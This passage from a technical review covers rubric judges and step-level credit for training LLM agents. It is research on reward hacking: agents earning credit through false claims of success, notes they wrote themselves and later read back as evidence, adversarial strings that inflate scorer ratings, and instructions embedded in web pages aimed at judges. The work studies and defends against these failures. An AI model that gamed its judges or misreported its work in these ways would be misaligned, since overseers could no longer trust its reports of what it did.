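| Counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Counterfactual credit almost closed the gap, and the team also solved more tasks. The monitor's errors were mostly in favor of failing code, which it scored at 0.5 or higher on 40.5% of all tasks. It scored working code below 0.5 on 1.3%.

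Subtraction can remove some of this bias. If the monitor adds 0.3 to every plausible program, the extra 0.3 appears in both scores and cancels out. But if the monitor adds 0.3 only when an agent praises the team's work, replacing that message removes the bonus from one score, and the agent gets credit for the praise. Subtraction should therefore help more with general leniency than with a preference for a particular style.

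The small gap may have other explanations. Park's method multiplies each agent's advantage by its credit. Counterfactual credits are differences between scores, so they are often smaller than the scores, which may have weakened the agents' training. The multiplication can also reinforce a bad contribution, because a below-average attempt has a negative advantage, and multiplying it by negative credit gives a positive number. The comparison has no untrained team, so it doesn't show how much of the gap training created. The project also tested only one pair of models on one type of task. Counterfactual credit was the slowest rule to train because it required extra monitor calls.

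### From whole answers to agents' steps

Most of these experiments, including CHERRL, Rubric Dropout, RubricArmor and the work of Mahmoud and colleagues, scored whole answers from models without tools. Tiwari and colleagues scored steps but combined the scores into one reward per attempt, and Park divided credit among agents. None of these experiments tested TRCA, DRACO or Dr.Credit.

The basic mechanism should carry over, because it only requires a judge whose mistakes favor one kind of behavior. Step credit might speed it up, since DRACO can concentrate the credit from a false pass on the message that misled the judge.

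TRCA is partly protected because a shortcut that turns successes into failures loses the part of the reward that depends on the true outcome, but this doesn't help in groups where every attempt fails.

No single DRACO criterion stays in place throughout training, which may offer some of the same protection as dropout, even though DRACO doesn't use the true outcome. But DRACO also discards criteria that every attempt passes, which concentrates the reward on criteria that separate attempts. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested POW3R, a method that similarly shifts weight toward such criteria. Its average reference score on medical questions was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. DRACO also keeps the same judge, so any tendency to pass partly met criteria could affect new criteria as much as old ones.

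DRACO's results on AppWorld are evidence against severe reward hacking during that experiment. The agent trained only on the judge's verdicts, yet its true success rate rose substantially. But training lasted only 100 updates. In CHERRL, four of the six cases of hacking began after training step 100, and in Yang, Guo and colleagues' medical run, the reference score kept rising until about step 240. Updates differ in size across these experiments, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but a longer DRACO run could still lead to reward hacking.

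The training judge's quirks probably don't explain Dr.Credit's gains on outside benchmarks. But at least two of the three benchmarks, ResearchQA and ResearchRubrics, also use rubrics, so they could miss the kind of loss that Mahmoud and colleagues found only when the reference judges compared answers without a rubric.

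## Judges that credit what the agent says over what it did

Training could exploit a judge's trust in the agent's own words. A trajectory contains both what the agent wrote and what the environment returned, and the agent's description of its progress doesn't prove that it made any. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists database fields, test results and transaction receipts as evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's description.

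A judge model receives the agent's account and the record of its actions and their results as one document, and the account is often easier to use. "The refund has been issued" nearly repeats the wording of a criterion, while the matching evidence may be a status code from twenty steps earlier. The account is also usually true, so a judge that relies on it will be right about most ordinary attempts. To reject a false claim, the judge has to detect that a record is missing. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions or the environment's responses, substantially raised judges' false positive rates.

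Judging an agent by what it says rather than what it did matters more when each step is scored separately, because the agent describes its own work at every step. If a judge gives one score to the whole attempt, a false claim in one step raises the score a little for all of them. With step credit, the same claim can determine the score for its step, and training then reinforces the words that made the claim.

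In DRACO, an agent's account of what it did can earn credit even when every verdict is right, because DRACO gives credit to the steps that the judge cites. Suppose the refund agent repeats the order number in its final message, and the judge cites that message instead of the lookup as proof that the agent found the right order. All three steps then have a quality of 0.5. In the winning attempt, the lookup's total credit falls from 133 to 67, and the total credit for the unfounded confirmation rises from 0 to 67.

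### Rewriting the rubric from known outcomes

A rubric can direct the judge to the evidence, but its writer has to know how a failed attempt can look successful. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) uses attempts with known outcomes to find this out. Its method, RubricForge, rewrites the rubric and leaves the judge model unchanged. It starts from a generic rubric and repeats three steps.

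1. The judge scores four attempts from a training set, and a program compares its verdicts with the true outcomes.
2. A model reads the rubric, the attempts that the judge got wrong and their true outcomes. It then writes a new rubric that describes signs of success or failure visible in the trajectory.
3. The judge tries the new rubric on a separate validation set.

After about 200 judging calls, RubricForge keeps the rubric that agreed best with the validation outcomes. The judge can then score new attempts without access to the environment or the true outcome.

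For τ-bench, Quinn and colleagues used 85 attempts for rewriting, 26 for validation and 62 for the final test. No task appeared in more than one set, so the rubric couldn't do well by describing particular tasks. But the tools and company policies stayed the same, so the final test doesn't show how well the rubric works in a new environment.

The table shows the results on the 62 test attempts, with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the judge.

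| Rubric | False passes (52 failures) | Missed successes (10 successes) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 9 | 8 |
| Generic, with four labeled examples | 17 | 7 |
| RubricForge | 6 | 8 |

RubricForge cut false passes by a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe the reduction as "about half". RubricForge missed no more successes than the generic rubric, but that rubric already missed eight of ten, so there was little room to do worse. The labeled examples made false passes much more common, so showing a judge some true outcomes isn't enough by itself to prevent them.

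The improvement comes from only three attempts. If the two rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same rubric a quarter of the time. On WebShop, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47 failures.

Some of the improvement may also come from the judge being stricter overall. The search maximizes agreement with the true outcomes, and about 85% of the τ-bench attempts failed, so a rubric can often gain agreement by passing fewer attempts. A judge that failed every attempt would have agreed with 84% of the test outcomes, compared with 77% for RubricForge.

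In one of the three corrected attempts, the booking tool had returned a payment error, but the agent reported a successful booking. With the new rubric, the judge correctly failed the attempt, but it also marked the authentication criterion as failed, although authentication had nothing to do with the payment. When assigning credit to steps, a rule like DRACO's could then wrongly blame the one where the agent identified the customer.

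This judge is too inaccurate to train an agent on, since only two of its eight passes were correct. Its Cohen's kappa with the true outcomes was 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a better judge, the Universal Verifier. On one test set, its kappa with human labels of success was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for WebJudge, an earlier judge, and it wrongly passed only 8% of the failures. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison with RubricForge is loose. Quinn and colleagues expect their rubrics to help stronger judges too, but they did not test this.

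### Judging what the environment returned

TRCA's tests read only an action and its effect on the environment, so a claim in the agent's reasoning can't earn credit. The agent's claims can still affect credit when they are part of an action. In Zhang and colleagues' search tasks, submitting an answer is an action, and a test can reward it for having the required format. Only the outcome reward checks whether the answer is right. A refund agent's message to the customer would also be an action. If a developer's test looked for the word "confirmed" in that message, the agent could pass it without issuing a refund.

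The judge in *Dr.Credit* sees the reasoning the agent wrote before each page visit. Under its prompt, the judge must count only evidence on the returned pages, and must not combine that evidence with facts from the reasoning to create support that the pages don't contain. It also has to name the pages that support each new point. These instructions are sensible, but they only help if the judge follows them. None of the ablations in *Dr.Credit* removes the reasoning to test whether the scores change.

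Dr.Credit has a stronger safeguard for search results that the agent never opens. The judge doesn't receive the agent's reasoning and has to copy an exact quote from a snippet for each match. A program could check that the quote is in the snippet.

The final report has less protection against unsupported claims, because the judge that applies the rubric receives only the question, the report and one criterion, and none of the pages from the agent's research. It can therefore give a high score to a claim that those pages don't support. A separate citation check compares claims with their sources, but it counts for much less of the reward than the rubric does.

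### Letting the judge inspect the environment

Sometimes the trajectory doesn't contain the evidence a judge needs. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that execution logs can omit important facts about the environment, and describes judges that use tools to look for them. In one *VeriCUA* (2026) example, an agent recorded three video clips when the user wanted one. Two judges passed the attempt, but a third, which inspected the stored files, found the mistake. In another case, the same two judges failed the agent, but the app's database showed that it had succeeded.

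*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared the two sources of evidence more systematically, using two judges with the same model and the same definition of harm. One judge read the trajectory, and the other inspected the environment with read-only tools without seeing the trajectory. The judges looked for harm rather than task success, but the problem is similar.

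| Of 127 confirmed harms | Number |
|---|---|
| Both judges found it | 66 |
| Only the judge inspecting the environment found it | 33 |
| Only the judge reading the trajectory found it | 10 |
| Neither found it | 18 |

Flagging an attempt when either judge reported harm caught 86% of harmful attempts, compared with 60% for the trajectory judge alone and 78% for the environment judge alone. It also raised false alarms on 15 of 86 harmless attempts, compared with 6 for the trajectory judge alone.

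Giving one judge both the trajectory and the environment worked less well than expected. On the same 150 attempts, this judge made an average of 7.4 calls to gather evidence, compared with 18.5 for the judge with only the environment. On the test set with human labels, it found 69% of the harms, while the two separate judges together found 77%. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge with an account of what happened checks less for itself. A developer who wants to check an agent's claims may therefore do better with two separate judges, and could withhold credit when they disagree.

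The final state of the environment isn't enough to assign credit to individual steps, though. It can show that no refund exists, but not which step went wrong. It also can't show that the agent told the customer there was one, because the message doesn't change the order system. Likewise, in eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge found, the agent's conduct was harmful but didn't change the environment. TRCA avoids part of this problem by reading the environment's response after every action.

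### When the returned content is unreliable

These methods protect against false claims by the agent, but not against false content from the environment. TRCA's search tests check whether a retrieved passage is relevant to the question, not whether it is true. A page with the wrong date for an event could therefore earn as much credit as a page with the right one.

Dr.Credit is somewhat less vulnerable during training because its judge receives trusted reference evidence with each criterion, which could help it detect contradictions. A developer in a new environment might not have such references. The citation check wouldn't replace them, because its judge is prompted to ignore the source's authority. A citation gets full marks if the report accurately repeats what the page says, even if the page is wrong.

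Web pages and tool results can also contain instructions that affect the judge. The verifier in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) treats everything in the trajectory as untrusted evidence and is prompted to ignore any instructions in it. Ignoring instructions guards against a page that tries to change the judging procedure, but not against a page that contains false information.

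A judge can also mistake an agent's claims for evidence when the agent can write to its environment. If the refund agent saves a note saying "refund confirmed" and later opens it, the note comes back as a tool response, and a judge that trusts all tool responses would count it as evidence. To prevent this, the developer would need to record who wrote each piece of content, or accept confirmations only from systems that the agent can't edit.

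### Weighting agents by their past contributions

In a team, one agent's account becomes another agent's input, so a false claim can spread before any judge sees it. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give more weight to agents that have contributed to good answers in the past. Each agent starts with the same credibility, such as 0.5. After every question, the system updates it:

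new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The reward, between −1 and 1, measures the quality of the team's answer. The contribution measures how much the agent influenced that answer, and η is the learning rate. If η is 0.2 and the team gets a reward of −1, the score of an agent with a contribution of 0.6 drops from 0.5 to 0.44, while that of an agent with a contribution of 0.1 drops only to 0.49. A coordinating model then uses these scores when it combines the agents' answers to the next question.

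When the agents work separately, the system can calculate each agent's contribution with Shapley values, which average the change in reward from adding that agent's answer to each possible subset of the others. When the agents talk to each other, a judge estimates their contributions from the conversation.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five small models in which three agents were adversaries, instructed to introduce errors. Credibility scores raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B teams on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65% to 75.5%. Nearly all the other teams also improved, but Mistral-7B teams lost 7 points in one test on research questions. In another test, on mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of 31% whether the team had one adversary or four.

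Simple majority voting did better on GSM8K, even though most of the agents were adversaries. This was possible because the adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer after talking to the others. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that their adversaries were synthetic and typically became easier to influence over several rounds. Real adversaries could be more sophisticated and harder to detect.

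The method also depends heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge lowered the Qwen teams' accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. If the judge rewards confident accounts, agents that write them will gain credibility and have more influence on later answers. Because the method assigns credibility to agents rather than steps, a false claim from a usually reliable agent gets more weight than the same claim from a less reliable one.

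### Auditing the rubric on four axes

A developer could also test a rubric for weaknesses before using it. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit with four axes.

- **Structure** is whether each criterion is well written. It should measure one thing, for example, and the judge should be able to answer it from the record it receives.
- **Reliability** is whether scores stay the same across different judges, repeated runs and rewordings of the rubric.
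- **Preference fit** is how well the rubric captures people's preferences between two responses.
- **Robustness** is how well the rubric resists responses written to score highly while violating a criterion's intent.

To measure robustness, one model writes responses meant to score high while violating the criterion, and the judge scores them. A separate model, which doesn't see the scores, checks whether each high-scoring response really violates the criterion. The fooling rate is the share of all attempts that score high and are confirmed as violations.

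The table compares rubrics from five earlier methods with those from PReMISE, using one measure for each axis. Structure is scored out of 5, and a score of 1 for agreement between judges means perfect agreement.

| Source of the rubric | Structure | Agreement between judges | Preferences predicted (%) | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 67.5 | 51.7 |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 68.7 | 29.7 |
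| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 68.2 | 50.2 |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 68.1 | 43.9 |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 68.2 | 33.0 |
| PReMISE, before repair | 4.21 | 0.53 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| PReMISE, repaired for robustness | 4.39 | 0.52 | 64.9 | 36.0 |

No rubric source is best on all four measures. Judges are fooled least often when they use Auto-Rubric, but they also agree with each other least. They agree almost as much with each other when using Inverse CAI as when using AgentEval, yet they are fooled far more often with Inverse CAI. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that a rubric is hard to exploit, because they can all make the same mistake. A developer couldn't identify an easily exploited rubric from preference fit either, since the sources differ by less than 4 points on that measure but by 22 on the fooling rate.

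Roy and colleagues repair a rubric by showing a model some responses that scored too high and having it revise the criteria, for instance by stating what shouldn't earn credit. They accept a revision only if it lowers the fooling rate without reducing agreement too much on a development set. This cut PReMISE's fooling rate by 10.4 points with almost no loss of agreement. When they ignored agreement, the rate fell further, to 29.9%, but agreement dropped to 0.49.

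The fooling rates are approximate. When the checking model labeled a response as a violation, a majority of human annotators agreed only 72.7% of the time, so some of the counted failures may not be real. A stronger attacking model might also find weaknesses that this one missed.

Roy and colleagues audited rubrics for single responses, not agent trajectories. Rubrics for agents would need careful checking to ensure that the judge's record contains enough to answer each criterion. The judge can check "Told the customer that the refund was issued" from the agent's message alone, but to check "the order system recorded the refund before the agent announced it", it needs the system's response and the sequence of events. If the record omits that response, the judge can rely only on the agent's claim.

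## A test that would show whether rubric credit generalises

This section proposes a test of whether a rubric method still credits the right steps in a new environment, whether misleading trajectories fool its judge there, and whether training on the credit still improves the agent. No published study appears to have run the whole test, but several have built parts of it.

### What to vary

The test starts in an environment that the method's developers used. Researchers then change the tasks, tools, agent and judge one at a time, and finally all four together, making six conditions including the unchanged environment. The single changes show which change causes a drop in performance. The combined change matters because a judge might work well with new tools or a new agent, but not with both at once.

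In each condition, the judge scores three kinds of trajectory:

- **ordinary** trajectories, from agents that never trained on this judge's verdicts;
- **trained** trajectories, from agents that did, for long enough that reward hacking could appear;
- **conflict** trajectories, in which the agent's account and the evidence disagree.

For the conflict set, researchers can make four versions of each refund attempt by varying whether the order system recorded the refund and whether the agent reports one. The report conflicts with the record in two versions, and the other two serve as a comparison. A judge that always believes the agent gets half of the four right, as does a judge that fails every attempt, so neither shortcut scores well.

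Edited trajectories can contain traces of the editing. Before using the set, researchers should check whether a simple word-based classifier, like the one Xu and Gao used on planted errors, can pick out the edited versions.

### What to fix beforehand

The developers would freeze the procedure before the test begins, including the prompts, the judge, the credit formula, its constants and the length of training. DRACO could still write new criteria, because that is part of its procedure. DM-PRM could use a different formula for shopping only if its developers had written down in advance when to switch. For TRCA, someone outside the team would write the adapter in a fixed number of hours.

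A second team chooses the final environments and keeps them hidden from the developers. The team uses each environment for only one test, because once the developers have seen a result and revised their method, that environment can no longer show whether the method works somewhere new.

Chenchen Zhang's survey offers a form for such commitments, the CA-ID Card, where researchers state what the credit is supposed to measure, what a replay restores and how large an error they will tolerate. If the error exceeds the tolerance they set in advance, the claim is invalid. Independent researchers have not yet tried the card.

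The adversary starts after the defence is frozen, knows how the defence works and can keep changing its attack. It needs more than one kind of attack, because a scorer that resists one can fail against another. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise a step scorer's rating of flawed mathematics. The best string raised the smaller Skywork scorer's rating from 0.24 to 0.95, but the search failed against Qwen's scorer, whose rating fell from 0.66 to 0.44. Yet when they trained a model on the Qwen scorer's ratings, the model reached the maximum reward with no correct answers.

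One further training run should use a judge with a planted bias, as in Wang and colleagues' CHERRL. If the test misses the planted bias, then finding no bias in the real judge is little evidence that it has none. The researchers should plant several biases, since the model never exploited two of the eight in CHERRL.

### Controls for the training runs

Researchers retrain the agent in each hidden environment with the full method and with three controls.

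The uniform-credit control keeps the rubric but gives every step the same advantage. DRACO's formula also removes the effect of step length, so DRACO needs a second version of this control in which every step gets the same total advantage, regardless of its length.

Shuffled credit keeps the judge's step qualities, which are 1, 0.5 and 0 in the refund example, but shuffles them randomly among the steps before the formula is applied. Each update would still concentrate credit on some steps, but without any information about which steps deserved it.

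Training an agent with random reward shows how much it improves without any useful judgment. Random reward raised DRACO's base model from 69.4% to 74.0% on AppWorld's normal tasks, so 4.6 of the 15.9 points that full DRACO gained might not depend on the rubric.

In one experiment, targeted credit did no better than randomly placed credit. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent on a successor to τ-bench. They divided the same advantage evenly across all turns, only among turns that made measurable progress, or among random turns. The agent's average score on a partial-credit measure was 0.563 with even credit, 0.510 with targeted credit and 0.513 with random credit, compared with 0.522 before training.

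Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the limited information about progress available in the environment. Progress was visible only when the database changed, so in 98% of attempts a single turn received all the targeted credit. Success required five to eight tool calls, but the lookups among them received no credit. Rubric methods may avoid this problem because a rubric can credit lookups. The random-credit average also comes from only four training seeds, and on those seeds the difference between random and targeted credit could plausibly be anywhere from −0.07 to +0.10.

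Other experiments suggest that it helps to put credit in the right place. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies how much weight each step gives to step-level credit. Its agent solved 96.88% of ALFWorld tasks, about 4 points more than when the same weights were assigned to random steps. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026), which assigns credit to single tokens in competition mathematics, also found a benefit over shuffled credit. In the DM-PRM study, Fan and colleagues replaced the model's step scores with a crude rule that gave 0 to invalid, repeated or ineffective actions and 1 to everything else. The rule improved performance early on, but performance later fell below that of plain GRPO.

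With results pointing both ways, each new environment needs its own shuffled control.

### Comparing step credit with replay

Replay supplies the independent estimate of what each step was worth. Researchers choose eight random steps from each trajectory and restore the environment to just before each one. They then continue from the agent's actual action and from four alternatives sampled from the agent, 16 times each. The replay credit is

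replay credit = p_actual − (p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4) / 4

where each p is the share of continuations that succeed. Within each trajectory, they rank the eight steps by rubric credit and by replay credit, calculate the correlation between the rankings, and average it over all trajectories.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) is the closest existing study. It applied this formula to 172 steps from 43 ALFWorld trajectories, twice with different random seeds, using 27,520 continuations in all. The two sets of replay credits had an ordinary correlation of 0.736, but a rank correlation of only 0.330 across all the steps, because many steps made little or no difference to the outcome and chance largely decided their order. The median rank correlation within a trajectory was higher, at 0.60, but only 29 of the 43 trajectories had enough variation to calculate one.

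The proposed test therefore needs two sets of replays as well. If the two sets correlate at only 0.33, even perfect credit would correlate with one set at only about √0.33 = 0.57, assuming the errors in the two sets are independent. The test should compare rubric credit with that ceiling rather than with 1.

Haiyue Zhang also checked a judge model that rated each step −1, 0 or 1. Over 32 trajectories, its ratings had a median rank correlation with replay of 0.114. That is better than chance, but the advantage over one shuffled copy of those ratings was 0.026, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.266. This sample is too small to show whether such a judge is useful.

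A ranking of steps also doesn't compare actions in the same situation, as training does. Adding a constant to the credit of every action at one step can change that step's rank without changing the expected update. Researchers should therefore also rank the five actions at each step. The judge would score one finished attempt from each action, and the credit rule would turn the verdicts into credit as usual.

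**Sign errors** need more replays. Chen and colleagues derived the noise in a replay estimate with n actions and c continuations of each:

variance = σ² × n / (c × (n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the outcome, 0.25 at a 50% success rate. With five actions and 16 continuations, the standard deviation is 0.14. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2, researchers would need about 62 continuations per action. They could take the 100 steps with the largest apparent effects, replay each action another 64 times, and count how often rubric credit has the opposite sign. The second round has to use only the new continuations, because the largest first estimates are partly lucky ones.

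Some sign errors will come from the credit rule rather than the judge, as when DRACO reinforces bad steps in a winning attempt. Recalculating the credit after correcting the judge's verdicts would separate the two causes.

Replays also vary for technical reasons. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured credit for single tokens in mathematics problems and found that two identical passes gave different signs for 9% to 23% of comparable estimates. Giving the model its earlier text again, instead of resuming its saved internal state, raised that share by another 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of these changes were between zero and a small positive or negative number, so the test should count them separately from reversals between positive and negative. Software that makes the model's calculations independent of how requests are batched eliminated the disagreement.

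### Judge errors and retraining

Researchers calculate the false-pass rate, the share of unmet criteria wrongly marked as met, separately for ordinary, trained and conflict trajectories. They know the right verdicts for the conflict trajectories because they set the evidence. For the other two groups, a program can check some criteria and people have to check the rest.

During retraining, the main warning sign is a growing gap between judged and true success. The developers choose in advance what rubric score counts as judged success. Either a checker or people who don't see the rubric scores measure true success. Final task success, measured the same way, shows whether the method beat its controls.

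### How much data the test needs

For an accuracy p measured on n independent trajectories, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Who&When has 184 trajectories, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ±7 points. For the 58 trajectories from its hand-built system, the margin is about ±13 points, so a method that scores 50% on them might have a true accuracy of 40% or 60%.

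To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, researchers need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

trajectories in each condition. For false passes, the 385 must all be failures. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, that takes about 960 attempts.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide less information than attempts at different tasks. If the agent tries each task four times and the results for the same task have a correlation of 0.5, researchers need 2.5 times as many trajectories as they would if all results were independent, again about 960. Similarly, 300 verdicts from 20 trajectories are not 300 independent trials.

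A method should pass only if the 95% interval rules out a fall of more than a margin fixed in advance, here 10 points, because failing to detect a fall doesn't prove that there wasn't one. With 385 trajectories per condition, the interval is about ±7 points. An observed fall of 2 points would pass, because the true fall is probably no more than 9, but a fall of 5 would be inconclusive, because the true fall could plausibly be as large as 12.

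Requiring a pass in every condition makes the test harder to pass. If results were independent, a method with no real loss and an 80% chance of passing each of the five changed conditions would pass all five only 33% of the time. Using about 625 trajectories per condition would raise the chance of passing each one to 95%, and of passing all five to 77%.

If a judge makes no false passes in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-pass rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. This limit applies only to the kind of trajectory tested.

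More trajectories can't make up for too few environments. If a method passes in all five randomly chosen environments, it could still fail in up to 45% of the others. With ten, the limit is 26%.

The test would also need repeated training runs, which are scarce. Chenchen Zhang's survey found them in just 10 of the 42 papers it audited. If DRACO's runs varied as much as TRCA's did on ALFWorld, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, researchers would need about 12 runs with step credit and 12 without to have an 80% chance of detecting DRACO's 3.2-point gain on AppWorld. With three of each, they could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more.

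### What the replays would cost

For example, if the test uses AppWorld with eight steps per trajectory, the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.38. Detecting a drop of 0.1 in the average correlation from one environment to another then takes about 225 trajectories in each. Rounding up to 250 leaves some room for trajectories in which no step made a difference, but a pilot is needed to check whether that is enough.

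That gives 2,000 steps, each with five actions, 16 continuations and two sets of replays:

2,000 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 320,000 continuations

Gandhi and colleagues report that their trained agent cost $8.27 for one pass over AppWorld's 168 normal tasks, or about 4.9 cents per attempt. A continuation from a random step covers half the turns on average, but later turns cost more because the agent has a longer history to read. If a continuation costs two-thirds as much as a full attempt, each one costs 3.3 cents and the whole set costs about $10,500. The second round for sign errors adds about $1,000. Judging one finished attempt for each of the 10,000 actions adds about $1,700, at the rate Gandhi and colleagues paid for GPT-5.4 during training.

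On the tasks with unseen apps, an attempt cost 9.1 cents, so the 320,000 continuations would cost about $19,500. These figures exclude the cost of the computing needed to restore the environment and of the staff who would set it up.

Retraining is probably more expensive. The GPT-5.4 judge cost $1,607 per DRACO run, so 12 runs with step credit would cost about $19,300 in judging alone. Each run also needs eight high-end GPUs, and the controls need their own runs. A cheaper first stage could follow Zhou and colleagues, who collected one batch of attempts per seed and used it to update each version of the agent once. Any difference between versions then comes from the credit, not the data, but one update can't reveal reward hacking that develops slowly.

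### Parts that already exist

| Part of the test | Closest existing work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One procedure, retrained in several environments | TRCA, on ALFWorld, WebShop and search | Environments the developers hadn't seen |
| Uniform credit and random reward | Gandhi and colleagues | Repeated training runs and shuffled credit |
| Shuffled credit | Zhou and colleagues | A rubric judge |
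| Step credit checked against two sets of replays | Haiyue Zhang | DRACO, TRCA or Dr.Credit, and a second environment |
| Planted judge biases | Wang and colleagues | Agents that use tools |
| Increasingly strong attacks | Tiwari and colleagues | Observations from an environment |

### What would count as generalising

The margins below are suggestions. Developers should set them according to how serious a mistake would be, but halving a margin requires four times as many trajectories.

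| Result | What the test would have to show |
|---|---|
| Generalises | In every hidden environment, credit agrees with replay better than shuffled credit does, and its correlation falls by no more than 0.1. The false-pass rate rises by no more than 10 points for each kind of trajectory. Retraining beats uniform and shuffled credit on true success, and the gap grows by no more than 10 points. |
| Partly generalises | The method meets these standards for some changes or kinds of trajectory and clearly misses them for others. |
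| Fails | In the hidden environments, credit agrees with replay no better than shuffled credit does, with an interval narrow enough to exclude a useful advantage, or retraining raises judged success while true success falls. |
| Inconclusive | The intervals are too wide to decide. |

Anyone reporting a partial result should state its limits, such as "works for new tasks with familiar tools, but not after training against the judge". The result would also be partial if credit agreed with replay but retraining with it did no better than retraining with uniform credit. The method would then identify the right steps but not improve training.

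The test also needs an absolute limit on false passes, because a judge that already passes 30% of failures could pass 40% and stay within the relative margin. For an agent that issues refunds, the limit might be 1% on the conflict set, which means no false passes in 300 independent trials.

### If the environment can't be replayed

A payment, an email or a conversation with a customer can't be undone, but many working environments can be rebuilt, so replay isn't limited to simulators. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) restarted software-engineering agents partway through their tasks by opening a fresh copy of the system and repeating every earlier command. The copy matched the original in 707 of 708 cases. A company could do the same with a test copy of its order system.

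Recorded logs are a poor substitute for rerunning the task. When Gonuguntla switched to a different model early in a task, only 3% to 8% of the later states in the log still matched what happened. Logs can also leave out whatever explains the outcome. Suppose a refund agent can see an account flag that the log omits. It uses instant refunds for flagged accounts and manual ones for the rest, half of the orders each, and every refund succeeds. Two opposite situations would produce this same log. In the first, instant refunds would have worked for every order and manual ones only for unflagged accounts, so choosing an instant refund raises the success rate by 50 points. In the second, manual refunds would have worked for every order and instant ones only for flagged accounts, so choosing an instant refund lowers the rate by 50 points. Chenchen Zhang uses an example with this structure to prove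 that text records may not reveal even whether a step's credit is positive or negative.

A simulated customer can stand in for a real one, but this adds another source of error. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) warns that a simulator that drifts from the real environment can mislead an agent or verifier, and that overly cooperative simulated users make agents look more capable than they are.

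Developers could run a live experiment for common, low-risk choices. For example, the agent might choose at random between asking a customer for the order number and searching by email address. About 385 customers in each group would be enough to detect a difference between 60% and 50% success. This measures the average effect of a choice without replay, but not the value of a particular step. Neither replay nor a live experiment works for rare and irreversible actions, so a claim that credit is correct there would depend on trusting the judge.

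### If the adversary keeps adapting

No finite set of attacks can cover an adversary that studies the defence and tries something new. A test can also miss rare errors. A judge with a false-pass rate of 0.1% would get through 300 trials without an error 74% of the time. At that rate, a DRACO run of 100 updates, which produces 9,600 attempts, could contain about ten false passes, and training would reinforce whatever those passes have in common.

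The test can still support a narrower claim about how well the judge resists a specified adversary with a specified budget. Researchers should report the false-pass rate after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts to fool the judge, rather than a single figure. If the rate keeps rising with more attempts, that is a bad sign even if it is still low at 10,000.

The objection is also weaker for reward hacking, because the misleading trajectories come from the training process itself, which the test runs directly. Developers could train for several times longer in the test than they plan to in practice. This wouldn't cover a person who deliberately attacks the judge. That threat needs a separate team to attack the judge and to keep trying new attacks after the agent is in use.

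A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one, because a single reliable attack shows that the judge can be fooled. Developers can also rule out some attacks by design, for instance by having the judge accept confirmations only from records the agent can't edit.
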